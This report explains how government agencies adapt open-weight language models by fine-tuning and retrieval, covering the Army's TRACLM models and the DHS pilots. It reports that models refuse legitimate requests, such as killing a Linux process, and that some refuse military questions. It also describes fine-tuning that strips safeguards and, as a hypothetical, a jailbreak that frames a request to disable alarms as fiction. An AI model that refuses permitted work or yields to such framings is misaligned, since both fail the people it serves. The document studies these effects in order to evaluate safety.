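# Fine-tuning and retrieval with open-weight language models in government, and their effects on safety

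## Open weights, fine-tuning, retrieval and safety training

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own computers and alter. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine what text the model produces. With the best-known commercial systems, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to a hosted service. Many open-weight models are not fully open source, because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

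Government bodies adapt open-weight models to their own work in two main ways. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and adds relevant documents to the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. Both methods can improve answers in a specialised field, but they can also change how a model responds to dangerous requests. Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to refuse some requests, and it may no longer refuse them once an agency has fine-tuned it or added retrieval.

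### Why an agency may want the weights

Military and intelligence offices do much of their work on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection and so cannot reach a company's public servers. Brandon Stackpole, who manages a classified communications programme at the US Army's 7th Signal Command, argues in *Building a Specialized GPT*, an opinion piece for the military communications association AFCEA, that specialised models for classified work have to run on the government's own premises. Some developers of closed models will install them inside a classified cloud, but the agency then depends on a contract with that developer. To run an open-weight model, the agency needs the file, a licence that permits the use, and the hardware. According to Comanse (2025), in *Army Intelligence*, the team behind the Army chatbot CamoGPT hosts models published by companies such as Meta, Google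 and Mistral, and the chatbot handles material from both classified and unclassified networks.

A downloaded model stays the same until its owner replaces it. A supplier can update or withdraw a hosted model, so an agency that tested one in March may be using a different version in November. This difference matters to anyone who has to certify software or explain an old decision. However, a downloaded model does not automatically receive the developer's later safety fixes.

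Open weights also help with confidentiality. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that weights running on an organisation's own machines send nothing back to their developer. The software around the weights still could, which is one reason for the air gap. The newsletter also warns that without the training data, nobody can currently rule out that a developer has compromised a model's output, even if they own the weights.

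The same freedom also creates a safety risk. CFG's *Beyond the binary* stresses that a developer cannot contain a model after release. Others can fine-tune the model to get around its safeguards. An agency's own engineers can do this too, and may do so unintentionally.

### The models of 2023 and of late 2026

Several of the best-documented government projects started from two model families released in 2023. Meta released Llama 2 that July in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The French company Mistral followed in the autumn with Mistral 7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its developers found that it beat the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark they ran (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023, *Mistral 7B*), which made it attractive to anyone with little hardware. The US Army trained versions of both on its doctrine.

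Much stronger open-weight models exist now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated that the leader in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about three months behind the best publicly available proprietary model, and that the top American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) showed a wide gap on its index of harder and mostly private tests, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and the overall leader scored 58.

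Small models are still in use. Kimi's developer describes K3.1 Pro as "3T-class", which means roughly three trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as Mistral 7B. Few offices own machines that can run it, let alone retrain it. Researchers at Canada's National Research Council chose models of 1 to 8 billion parameters for a 2026 study of fine-tuning because those are the models people have a practical reason to tune.

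### From base model to chat model

A developer begins with pretraining. Software splits a very large body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and adjusts the model's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. The text for Llama 2 contained 2 trillion tokens (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Pretraining produces a base model, which may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since a list of questions is also a likely piece of text.

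To turn the base model into a chat model, Meta's team first trained it on 27,540 examples in which a person had written both a prompt and a good answer. Next came preference training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators wrote a prompt, looked at two answers from versions of the model and picked the better one. The team used more than a million of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives a score *r* to an answer *y* for a prompt *x*. The basic loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was

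−log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the score of the chosen answer rises above the score of the rejected one. The team then tuned the chat model towards answers that scored well.

Safety training applied the same methods to different material, in three steps. First, annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, along with the safe answers the model should give instead. A few thousand of these examples were enough for this step. Second, the team used preference training with a separate reward model for safety. Third, in a step it called context distillation, the team added an instruction to be safe and responsible to risky prompts, collected the model's answers, and trained the model to give those safer answers without the instruction.

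Two versions of Llama 2 Chat illustrate the effect of safety training. When asked to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version wrote a competent one about a robbed traveller who needed money to get home. The final version declined and explained that such emails are unethical and possibly illegal. On ToxiGen, a test for hateful language about groups of people, the share of toxic output from the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 21.25% for the base version to 0.00% for the chat version. Other parts of the chat training may have contributed to this drop, and the test covers offensive language, not other harmful output such as instructions for making a weapon.

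Safety training also produces false refusals, in which a model declines a legitimate request because something in it looks dangerous. Touvron and colleagues found them in about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but far more often in 210 prompts they had designed to look suspicious, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. Mistral's developers found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, when given its recommended safety instruction, refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, a routine computing task, saying that it is wrong to harm processes. It answered correctly without the instruction.

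Meta deliberately left safety training out of the base version of Llama 2. It did not filter toxic material out of the pretraining text, partly so that the model could be used for tasks such as detecting hate speech, and partly because it found that models with less filtered pretraining needed fewer examples to learn safe behaviour later. It therefore advised deploying Llama 2 models "only after significant safety tuning".

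### What fine-tuning can and cannot erode

The effect of fine-tuning on safety depends on the starting model. Tuning a chat model changes weights that already produce refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found weaker safeguards after tuning on entirely harmless data. A base model has little safety behavior to lose, although it sometimes imitates refusals found in web text. After tuning, it may well answer dangerous requests, but it would have done so before tuning too.

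Whether a team starts from a base model or a chat model affects what a comparison can show. Suppose a team trains the base version of Llama 2 on maintenance manuals and finds that the result refuses far less often than Llama 2 Chat. The gap mostly reflects Meta's chat and safety training, which the team's model never had, and shows almost nothing about the effect of the manuals. To measure that effect, the team has to test its own starting model before and after training. With a chat model, the remedy is to keep or restore the existing safety training, while with a base model somebody has to add safety training or put filters around the model.

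Some models are hard to classify as either base models or safety-trained chat models. Mistral 7B Instruct, the instruction-following version of Mistral 7B, is a chat model by most definitions, but its developers made it by tuning the base model on public instruction data and called it "a simple and preliminary demonstration". For safety, they recommended a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. With it, the model declined all 175 of their unsafe prompts. Jiang and colleagues give no figure for the same prompts without it, so it is unclear how much the refusals depended on the weights and how much on the system prompt. An agency that tunes this model, or only drops the system prompt, starts with weaker safeguards than one that tunes Llama 2 Chat.

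### Fine-tuning step by step

To fine-tune a model, an engineer loads its existing weights and feeds in a batch of examples. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The training software calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, moves the weight slightly in that direction, and continues to the next batch. One pass through all the data is called an epoch, and a project typically runs a few epochs.

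What a model learns from further training depends on the data. Continued pretraining uses raw text, such as field manuals, regulations or old reports, and every token counts towards the loss. The task is the same as in the original pretraining, but the text covers a narrower range of subjects. The model becomes better at predicting the field's acronyms and phrasing and learns some of its facts, but a base model trained this way is still a base model and will not reliably answer questions.

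Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of questions and answers. The model receives the question, but only the tokens of the answer count towards the loss, which is how Meta's team trained on its 27,540 examples. The model learns to give a certain kind of answer to a certain kind of question. Writing those pairs, or generating them with another model, usually takes more work than collecting manuals.

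Projects often train on raw text first and then on questions and answers. Stackpole's plan in AFCEA's piece follows a similar order, starting with unclassified military material, then adding classified libraries inside an air-gapped system, and ending with preference training in which cleared analysts rank the answers. Fine-tuning adds to a model that has already learned from a large part of the public web, and the model retains most of what it learned, so the piece goes too far in claiming that curated data ensure the model "only knows what we want it to know".

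Fine-tuning is attractive largely because it takes much less computing power than pretraining. Pretraining the smallest Llama 2 model took 184,320 hours of processor time on specialised chips. Vishnubhotla and colleagues ran all their fine-tuning experiments on a single chip of the same general type.

### LoRA

That was possible because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual method for fine-tuning with limited computing resources. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it needs memory for all those updates and produces a complete new copy of the model for each task. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) suspected that the change a model needs for a new task is much simpler than the model, and that two thin matrices could represent that change.

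Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply whatever passes through them. Take one such matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns. LoRA freezes *W* and trains two others, *B* with *d* rows and *r* columns and *A* with *r* rows and *k* columns, where the rank *r* is a small number that the engineer chooses. The adapted matrix is

W′ = W + BA

The product *BA* has the same shape as *W*, so the two can be added, but it takes far fewer numbers to specify. (In practice the software also multiplies *BA* by a fixed scaling constant.) Suppose *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, the size of one of the attention matrices in each layer of Mistral 7B, and the rank is 16:

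| | Size | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| *W*, frozen | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| *B*, trained | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |
| *A*, trained | 16 × 4,096 | 65,536 |
| *B* and *A* together | | 131,072 |

The trained numbers come to 1/128 of the original, or about 0.8%, and doubling the rank doubles that share. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices at rank 4 and cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

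Training starts with *B* set to zero, so *BA* is also zero and the adapted model starts out identical to the original. After training, the engineer can keep *A* and *B* in a separate file, called an adapter, or add *BA* to *W* so that the model runs as fast as before. Subtracting *BA* again restores the original weights.

LoRA can weaken the effects of safety training even though it leaves the original weights unchanged. When the adapter is in use, the model computes with *W* + *BA*, and a small *BA* can be enough to change how it responds to a harmful request. An agency that dislikes the result can remove the adapter to restore the original chat model, including its refusals.

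### Retrieval step by step

Retrieval, also called grounding or retrieval-augmented generation, gives a model information at the moment of the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the version that gave the method its name. They joined a language model, which holds facts in its weights, to a searchable index of Wikipedia. A present-day system built on an agency's own files works roughly like this:

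1. Software splits the documents into short passages. The original system used passages of 100 words, as *Retro-li* (2024), a later paper on retrieval, recounts.
2. A smaller model, the encoder, turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar content get similar vectors. The system stores these in an index.
3. When a user asks a question, an encoder turns the question into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors lie closest. The survey *Augmenting LLMs with Knowledge* (2023) describes the original measure of closeness, the inner product: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results and keep the K passages with the highest totals.
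4. The system inserts those passages into the prompt beside the question, usually with an instruction to rely on them and cite them.
5. The model writes its answer.

Lewis and colleagues also trained parts of their system together. Most agencies don't need to do this and can use an unmodified chat model for the final step. When a regulation changes, the agency replaces the document and indexes it again. By contrast, according to *Retro-li*, facts held only in the weights are hard, and sometimes practically impossible, to correct. Citations let a reader check the answer against the source.

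Retrieval does not force the model to use the passages it receives. According to AFCEA's piece, a model with retrieval "isn't allowed to answer from memory", but this restriction is normally just a sentence in the prompt. The search can miss the right passage, and the model can misread a passage or fall back on what it learned in training. Retrieval does not alter the safety training in the weights, but it does change the prompt. Developers train refusals mostly on short conversational requests, not on questions with several pages of documents attached.

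### Refusal rates, harmful responses and judges

Judging whether an adaptation has damaged safety involves rates that are easy to confuse. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines on grounds of safety or policy. The harmful-response rate is the share to which it gives a harmful answer. Suppose a water authority gives its chat model 100 harmful requests, such as how to disable the alarms at a pumping station without anyone noticing. The model declines 80 of them. It answers another 12 harmlessly, for instance by explaining in general terms why the alarms exist and whom to call about a fault. For the remaining 8, it gives harmful instructions that somebody could use. Its refusal rate is 80%, and its harmful-response rate is 8%.

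The authority then fine-tunes the model on its repair procedures and repeats the test. This time the model declines 60 requests, answers 31 harmlessly and gives 9 harmful answers. The refusal rate has fallen by 20 percentage points, while the harmful-response rate has risen by one point, or one answer in 100. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that the tuning had made the model much less safe.

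One of the testers now rewrites a refused request as a scene from a novel, in which an old engineer explains the alarms to an apprentice. This is a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse. A model can do well on plain requests and badly on jailbreaks, so a refusal rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of prompt was used. The reader also needs to know whether the requests were harmful, because a high refusal rate on harmless requests is a fault.

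To test a model's safety, researchers have to classify its answers. For Llama 2, Meta had three people rate each answer to about 2,000 prompts and took the majority view. Because human rating is slow and expensive, many researchers instead use a judge model, a language model that reads the request and the answer and returns a label. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used two judge models. Meta's Llama Guard 3 labels answers as safe or unsafe, while the judge that comes with the SORRY-Bench test set, a fine-tuned Mistral 7B, classifies them as complying with the request or refusing it.

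Even a modest number of errors by the judge can outweigh the effect under study. Suppose that the water authority's judge catches all 8 harmful answers in the first test but also flags 5 harmless ones. The authority would record a rate of 13% instead of 8%, and that 5-point error would be five times the real change after tuning. The comparison might still be valid if the judge erred equally often in both tests. But fine-tuning changes the style and coherence of a model's answers, and the Canadian researchers found that their safety judge labelled some answers unsafe when they were merely incoherent. The error can therefore grow with tuning and look like a loss of safety.

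## TRACLM: Llama 2 and Mistral trained on US Army doctrine

TRACLM is a family of small language models that the US Army's Research and Analysis Center (TRAC) trained on Army publications. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes the first three versions, including most of the training settings and the prompts used to produce data. The project shows a good deal about accuracy, but very little about whether training on Army text weakens refusals, because all the versions start from base models.

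### Why the Army wanted its own model

In October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, TRAC's analysts were supporting Project Convergence, a large Army experiment that tests whether technologies still in development work together. They had to turn each day's output into something senior leaders could use almost immediately, and do so on classified networks. They used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise documents, sort them by topic and label their sentiment. T0 handled much of the material but did poorly on Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. The analysts couldn't switch to a commercial model, partly because of the classified setting and partly because few were available.

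TRAC therefore tried to add Army knowledge to an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. The team assumed that unclassified doctrine would contain enough of that knowledge. It also assumed that the text would need little cleaning because the model had already learned English, but it dropped this assumption after the first version.

### The training text

In March 2023 and April 2024, the team's scripts downloaded publications from the public website of the Army Publishing Directorate. The collection contained 4,329 unclassified documents and about 82 million tokens after cleaning. (The Research and Analysis Center's *Model Card for traclm-v2-7b-base* gives 90 million for the second version.) Llama 2 was pretrained on about 24,000 times as much text.

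Only part of the training text is doctrine in the narrow sense of how the Army fights. Field manuals, techniques publications and doctrine publications make up about 27% of the tokens. Regulations, administrative pamphlets and general orders make up 39%, so the collection contains more text about how the Army administers itself than about operations. Technical manuals make up another 15%. General orders account for 2,901 of the documents but only a tenth of the text.

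### Versions 1 and 2

For version 1, Ruiz and Sell started with RedPajama-INCITE-Base-3B, a base model from Together Computer. They converted the Army text to lower case, tidied the spacing and trained the model on it for one epoch, which took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors. The loss stopped improving within the first quarter of the run. Because the training used only raw text, the result was still a base model.

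Version 2 used the Llama 2 7B base model and cleaner text, with tables of contents, references and acknowledgements removed. The team first continued pretraining the model on the Army corpus for five epochs, then instruction-tuned it for five epochs on Alpaca, a public set of about 52,000 general questions and instructions with answers written by GPT-4. The two stages took 4.5 and 3.5 hours on eight processors. TRAC's hardware was sufficient for full fine-tuning, so the team did not need LoRA.

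The second stage made the model usable as a chatbot, but it struggled with follow-up questions. Ruiz and Sell suspected that the instruction set was too small and, more importantly, that it contained nothing about the Army. The model's training data had included Army vocabulary only in running text, never in examples of answering questions. The Research and Analysis Center's *Model Card for traclm-v2-7b-instruct* warns of "extreme hallucination", meaning fabricated output, and restricts the model to research.

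### Version 3 and its synthetic questions

For version 3, the team turned the corpus itself into about 500,000 question-and-answer pairs. Writing that many by hand would have been impractical, so it used Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, a larger chat model from Mistral. Data that a model writes for training another model are called synthetic data. The procedure was a loop:

1. Software splits the corpus into chunks.
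2. For each chunk and each category of question, Mixtral writes one question and its answer, using only the information in the chunk.
3. A second prompt asks the model to evaluate the pair.
4. If the pair falls below a quality threshold, the model tries again, up to ten times.
5. If no attempt passes, the software labels the chunk unsuitable, and the team drops it from the final set.

Five of the categories covered summarising, using Army vocabulary correctly, judging whether one statement follows from another, commonsense reasoning, and writing a new paragraph that supports or contradicts the source. A sixth needed no generation because the software cut a passage partway through and used the rest as the answer. The categories come from a Microsoft method that turns specialist text into reading-comprehension exercises. Its developers applied the method to medicine, finance and law.

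The check in step 3 can miss errors, because a model that misunderstands an Army term when writing an answer may misunderstand it again when grading. Ruiz and Sell print one pair with this problem as a "high-quality" example. It expands MEB as "Marine Expeditionary Brigade" in a passage about securing a support area, which is the job of the Army's maneuver enhancement brigade. It also expands BCT as "battalion combat teams" instead of "brigade combat teams". Mixtral probably filled in acronyms that the chunk did not explain. The paper does not report an error rate for the 500,000 pairs, and one example is not enough to estimate it, but these mistakes are in the vocabulary that the project set out to teach.

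The team shuffled the Army pairs together with about 300,000 general ones and trained the Mistral 7B base model on the mixture in a single stage. Training took 26 hours on four processors, or about 72 hours including generating the data. The Research and Analysis Center's *Model Card for traclm-v3-7b-instruct* reports that the loss on examples held back from training fell from 1.61 to 1.06 over the first two epochs, then rose to 1.09 in the third, while the loss on the training examples kept falling. This pattern usually means that a model has begun to memorise its training examples, so two epochs might have been enough.

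### How MilBench works

The team had compared versions 1 and 2 by reading their answers to a fixed set of prompts. To score models numerically, the team built MilBench, a collection of multiple-choice tests with software to run them. Four of the tests, with 10,000 questions each, come from MilGLUE, an earlier military language benchmark by MIT Lincoln Laboratory and an Army programme office. The model must fill in a missing word in one test, and in the others decide whether one sentence follows another, whether a sentence paraphrases a paragraph, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The fifth, the Combined Army Test Bank, has 577 questions from courses at the US Military Academy at West Point and the Army's staff college. MilBench also includes two general tests, MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions.

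To score a question, the software takes the five most probable first tokens of the model's answer and counts the most probable valid option among them as the model's choice. This is fast, and it can still work when the model is most likely to begin with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". But if none of the five tokens is a valid option, the model gets no credit for the question, even if it could have answered correctly.

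That probably explains why base models do so badly. The Mistral 7B base model averaged 8.5% and scored zero on all four MilGLUE tests. TRACLM version 2 averaged 4.2% after its first training stage, five epochs of Army text, and 52.2% after its second, instruction tuning on general questions. The second stage taught it nothing about the Army, so most of that rise must come from following the test format better. MilBench therefore can't show how much the continued pretraining contributed.

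### Scores

These are the percentages of correct answers that Ruiz and Sell report, rounded to one decimal place. "Mistral Instruct" is short for Mistral 7B Instruct.

| Test | v1 | v2 | v3 | Mistral Instruct v0.1 | Mistral Instruct v0.3 | Mixtral | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army exam questions | 31.5 | 57.7 | 69.9 | 60.8 | 64.3 | 70.3 | 72.9 |
| Missing word | 50.5 | 51.2 | 78.2 | 66.2 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 75.1 |
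| Next sentence | 36.3 | 65.3 | 85.6 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| Paraphrase | 67.1 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 66.5 | 43.8 | 67.5 |
| Same meaning | 23.2 | 73.6 | 73.3 | 73.7 | 71.4 | 73.9 | 63.4 |
| MMLU | 24.2 | 44.6 | 61.3 | 52.0 | 58.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 20.0 | 33.0 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 57.7 | 71.6 | 36.4 |
| Average | 36.1 | 52.2 | 69.2 | 62.7 | 68.4 | 66.0 | 63.1 |

Version 3 has the highest average, ahead of Mixtral, the model that wrote its Army questions. But its lead comes entirely from the next-sentence and paraphrase tests, where Mixtral scores close to or below what guessing would produce on a two-way question. On the other five tests, Mixtral averages 72.1% and version 3 averages 66.6%. A model that does well on the exam questions and on MMLU should be able to tell whether one sentence follows another, so Mixtral's low scores may have more to do with how the questions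 were worded than with Army knowledge.

On the exam questions, the test that comes closest to measuring what an officer knows, version 3 scores slightly below Mixtral and Llama 3 8B, by about 2 and 17 questions out of 577. It scores 9 points, or about 50 questions, above Mistral Instruct v0.1, which shares its base model. This is the best evidence that the model learned something from the Army training. On TruthfulQA, it scores 21 points below Mixtral but slightly above Mistral Instruct v0.1, so there is no sign in the table that the Army training made the model less truthful by this narrow measure.

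The size of TRACLM version 3's lead depends heavily on which model it is compared with. In their main comparison, Ruiz and Sell used Mistral Instruct v0.1, which version 3 beats by 6.5 points on average. Their appendix also has scores for Mistral Instruct v0.3, a later release with no special Army training, which version 3 beats by 0.8 points.

Version 1, the weakest model in the family, scored 67.1% on the paraphrase test, more than version 3. Ruiz and Sell call this result anomalous but don't explain it. Several unrelated models also scored between 65% and 68% on this test, and several scored between 73% and 74% on the same-meaning test. One possible explanation is that about two thirds of the paraphrase questions have the same correct answer, and that some models give that answer nearly every time. The paper doesn't report the balance of answers, which would show whether this is right.

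### How much of the gain came from Army text

Between versions 2 and 3 the team changed the base model, the Army data, the general data and the number of training stages, so comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. Comparing version 3 with Mistral Instruct v0.1 doesn't isolate the effect of the Army data either, because that model had no Army data but also had different general instruction data. That would require a copy of the Mistral 7B base model tuned only on the 300,000 general pairs, which the evaluation did not include.

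The tests and the training text may also overlap. Ruiz and Sell describe MilBench's tasks as "derived from doctrine and assessments", and TRAC trained version 3 on nearly everything unclassified that the Army publishes. They do not report removing test passages from the training corpus. Training on a passage makes it easier for a model to supply a missing word or recognise the next sentence. The size of this advantage is unknown, but it may have been small, since Mistral Instruct v0.3 came within two points of version 3 on both of those tests without TRAC's training. The team took the staff-college exam questions from online study guides, which could have been in any of the models' pretraining data.

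Park, In and colleagues (2026), in *SALUTE*, used several of these controls. The researchers, from two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, adapted the base version of Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, to US military publications and defence news. They kept the 1,200 passages used for the test questions out of all training data and compared different combinations of training stages. The starting model answered 72.0% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Instruction tuning alone raised this to 80.3%, and continued pretraining followed by instruction tuning raised it to 85.1%. Training on the raw text therefore added almost five points to the gain from instruction tuning alone, which supports TRAC's original idea. However, the same process generated the training and test questions, so some of the total gain may reflect familiarity with their style.

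### Faults in use

Ruiz and Sell also compared version 3's answers with those of Zephyr, a general chat model built on the same Mistral base. When they asked about "retrograde", Zephyr explained the apparent backward motion of planets, while version 3 correctly described it as an organised movement away from the enemy. Version 3 also correctly identified Class III supplies as fuel and Class V as ammunition, which Zephyr got wrong.

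Even the best of these answers, version 3's list of the eight principles of sustainment, contains an error. Ruiz and Sell credit it with "perfect recall", but it includes "awareness" where Army doctrine has "integration". Version 3 still did far better than Zephyr by getting seven of the eight right, but the wrong item looks as plausible as the others, and Ruiz and Sell, both Army specialists, apparently missed it.

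Ruiz and Sell saw Version 3 produce more false output as a conversation approached the model's limit of 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words including its own answer. They suspect that terse Army writing contributed by teaching the model to write briefly. The limit also rules out summarising long transcripts, which is close to the work TRAC was doing in 2022.

With certain prompts, version 3 confidently claims that OpenAI created it. The general part of its training data contained statements saying so, which the team had not removed. The claim does little harm, but it shows that the model learned behaviour from other companies' models without anyone at TRAC choosing it. It could have learned to refuse requests, or to answer dangerous ones, in the same way.

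### Versions 4 and 5

The Army's Transformation Decision Analysis Center (TDAC) built version 4 by training the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, another Alibaba model, for three epochs on eight processors. TDAC's model card includes the full training configuration but no test results, so it does not show whether version 4 improves on version 3. Its entry for intended uses and limitations reads only "More information needed". The training file's name contains "slimorca", which is also the name of a public set of general instruction data, but the card does not describe the file's contents.

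Version 5 is built on the 13-billion-parameter base model of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI. According to The Research and Analysis Center's *Model Card for traclm-v5-13b-instruct*, it is the first TRACLM model trained in tool calling, which means writing requests that other software carries out. The center still warns of "significant hallucination". A model that calls tools can put fabricated details in its requests as well as its answers, and the software can then act on them.

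General models have meanwhile improved on military subjects. The US Army War College (2026) describes a different test, also called MilBench, in which four commercial models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, took an oral examination before faculty panels. No faculty member failed any of them. TRAC originally complained that general models knew too little about the Army, which is now a weaker reason to retrain one, though the need for a model that runs on a classified network remains.

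### Classification by compilation

TRACLM was trained only on public documents, so Ruiz and Sell consider it very unlikely to produce classified content. Their one reservation is "classification by compilation", which they don't define. Under US rules, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that qualifies for classification and that no single item reveals.

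Suppose one public bulletin describes a fault in a vehicle, a second document names the units that use it, and a third gives the date when replacement parts will arrive. An adversary who read all three could work out which units will be short of vehicles, and until when, even though each document is harmless alone. An analyst could always have combined such documents by hand, but a language model trained on thousands of them might do so when answering an ordinary question, without the user or the model's owner noticing that the answer is sensitive.

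Checking each training document for classified material does not remove this risk, since every document would pass. Refusal training is also poorly suited to it, because the question and the individual facts in the answer may each look harmless. TRACLM also fabricates information, so a reviewer would have to work out whether a sensitive-looking answer was true. Ruiz and Sell did not measure the risk but invited other researchers to use TRACLM to do so.

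### Refusals and harmful output

The paper and its appendix report no test of refusals or harmful output, and neither do the model cards for versions 2 to 5. The paper's section on safety and security covers false answers, classification, and the need to keep MilBench's questions and leaderboard private. MilBench could not have tested for refusals or harmful output, because it checks only the first token of an answer for a valid option. If a model's most probable response began with "I cannot help", the software would either choose a less probable valid option or give the model no credit.

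Every version of TRACLM began from a base model, so the Army text had no safety training to erase, and comparing version 2 with Llama 2 Chat would not show the effect of the Army text. Any tendency to refuse probably came from the instruction data, since GPT-4 wrote the answers for version 2 and may have declined some requests. Ruiz and Sell do not report whether the data include refusals.

TRAC could isolate the effect of the Army data fairly cheaply by tuning the Mistral 7B base model once on the 300,000 general pairs and once on the full 800,000, then giving both models the same harmful requests. A lower refusal rate in the second model would suggest that the Army pairs had weakened whatever tendency to refuse the general pairs had taught.

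Ruiz and Sell leave preference training to future work. They propose direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, using examples from recorded conversations with earlier versions of TRACLM. This would not necessarily make the model safer. In the defence-specific part of the preference data that Park and colleagues built, the worse answers were incomplete, too general or poorly grounded in the source, so they taught answer quality rather than refusal. To teach refusals, TRAC would have to include dangerous requests and decide which ones an Army model should decline. That decision is harder than for a public chatbot because soldiers have legitimate questions about weapons and terrorism. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that many chat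 models refuse such questions, though they did not test TRACLM.

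## Homeland Security pilots and CamoGPT: retrieval as an alternative to retraining

TRAC put Army knowledge into a model's weights, while the Army team behind the chatbot CamoGPT left published models unchanged and let users supply documents with their questions. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also tried open models in 2024 to search criminal investigation files, but it has disclosed much less about how it adapted them.

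### The three Homeland Security pilots

In March 2024, DHS announced three generative AI pilots with a combined budget of about $5 million, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. TechYes, citing a New York Times report, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as partners. It is unclear which company's models went to which pilot.

US Citizenship and Immigration Services used a model to train officers who interview refugees. The interviews last about three hours, and experienced staff often had to leave their normal work to play the applicant in practice sessions. Washington Technology's *DHS generative AI pilot embraces hiccups of emerging tech* (2024) describes a pilot in which trainees typed questions and the model answered as an invented refugee. Michael Boyce, director of DHS's AI Corps, wanted the model to fabricate a little, because real interviews go through interpreters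 and real accounts aren't always consistent. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said the department was training machines to act like refugees, according to Dastin's *US explores AI to train immigration officers on talking to refugees*. "Training" here could mean fine-tuning, or only writing a prompt that describes the character, which would probably be enough for this job.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) tested whether a model could help local governments draft hazard mitigation plans, which they need to qualify for some federal funding. According to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*, the tools used public FEMA documents and existing plans. That sounds like retrieval, but FEMA named neither the model nor the method, and its staff could instead have pasted documents into prompts.

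The third pilot, at Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), is the most relevant. HSI, which investigates transnational crime, used language models to summarise investigative reports and to find key words and phrases across documents. DHS concluded that open-source models gave HSI "the flexibility necessary to experiment and measure effectiveness", as quoted in Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order*. HSI planned to keep testing and optimising them, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. Neither outlet names the models. Of the three reported partners, only Meta was then publishing the weights of its leading language models, so a version of Llama is the most likely candidate.

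HSI's method is also uncertain. Searching reports and summarising the results is consistent with retrieval, but a model could instead have summarised every file in advance so that ordinary search software could find the right ones. "Optimising" could mean fine-tuning, improving prompts or adjusting settings.

DHS says the search tool helped detect fentanyl networks and advance child exploitation investigations, according to FedScoop's *DHS reveals new artificial intelligence playbook*. The article gives no figures on how often the tool missed a relevant report, wrote a wrong summary or refused a request. Refusals could matter a great deal because files on child abuse and drug trafficking are full of material that safety training teaches chat models to avoid. An investigator could miss a lead if the model declined to summarise part of a file.

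### The playbook and later systems

In January 2025, DHS (2025) published a playbook that shares lessons from the pilots with other public bodies. It notes that some AI systems are expensive under existing cloud contracts, that open-weight models may cost less, and that police work may require models that run in secure environments. According to Biometric Update's *DHS unveils ‘playbook’ for deployment of AI by the public sector*, the playbook also calls for staff to check model output and for testing against deliberate attacks.

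It is unclear what became of the three pilot tools, but the department's use of generative AI grew quickly. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 5 uses at DHS in 2023 and 36 in 2024. In December 2024, the department opened an internal chatbot to about 19,000 headquarters employees, according to Boyce's *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools* (2024).

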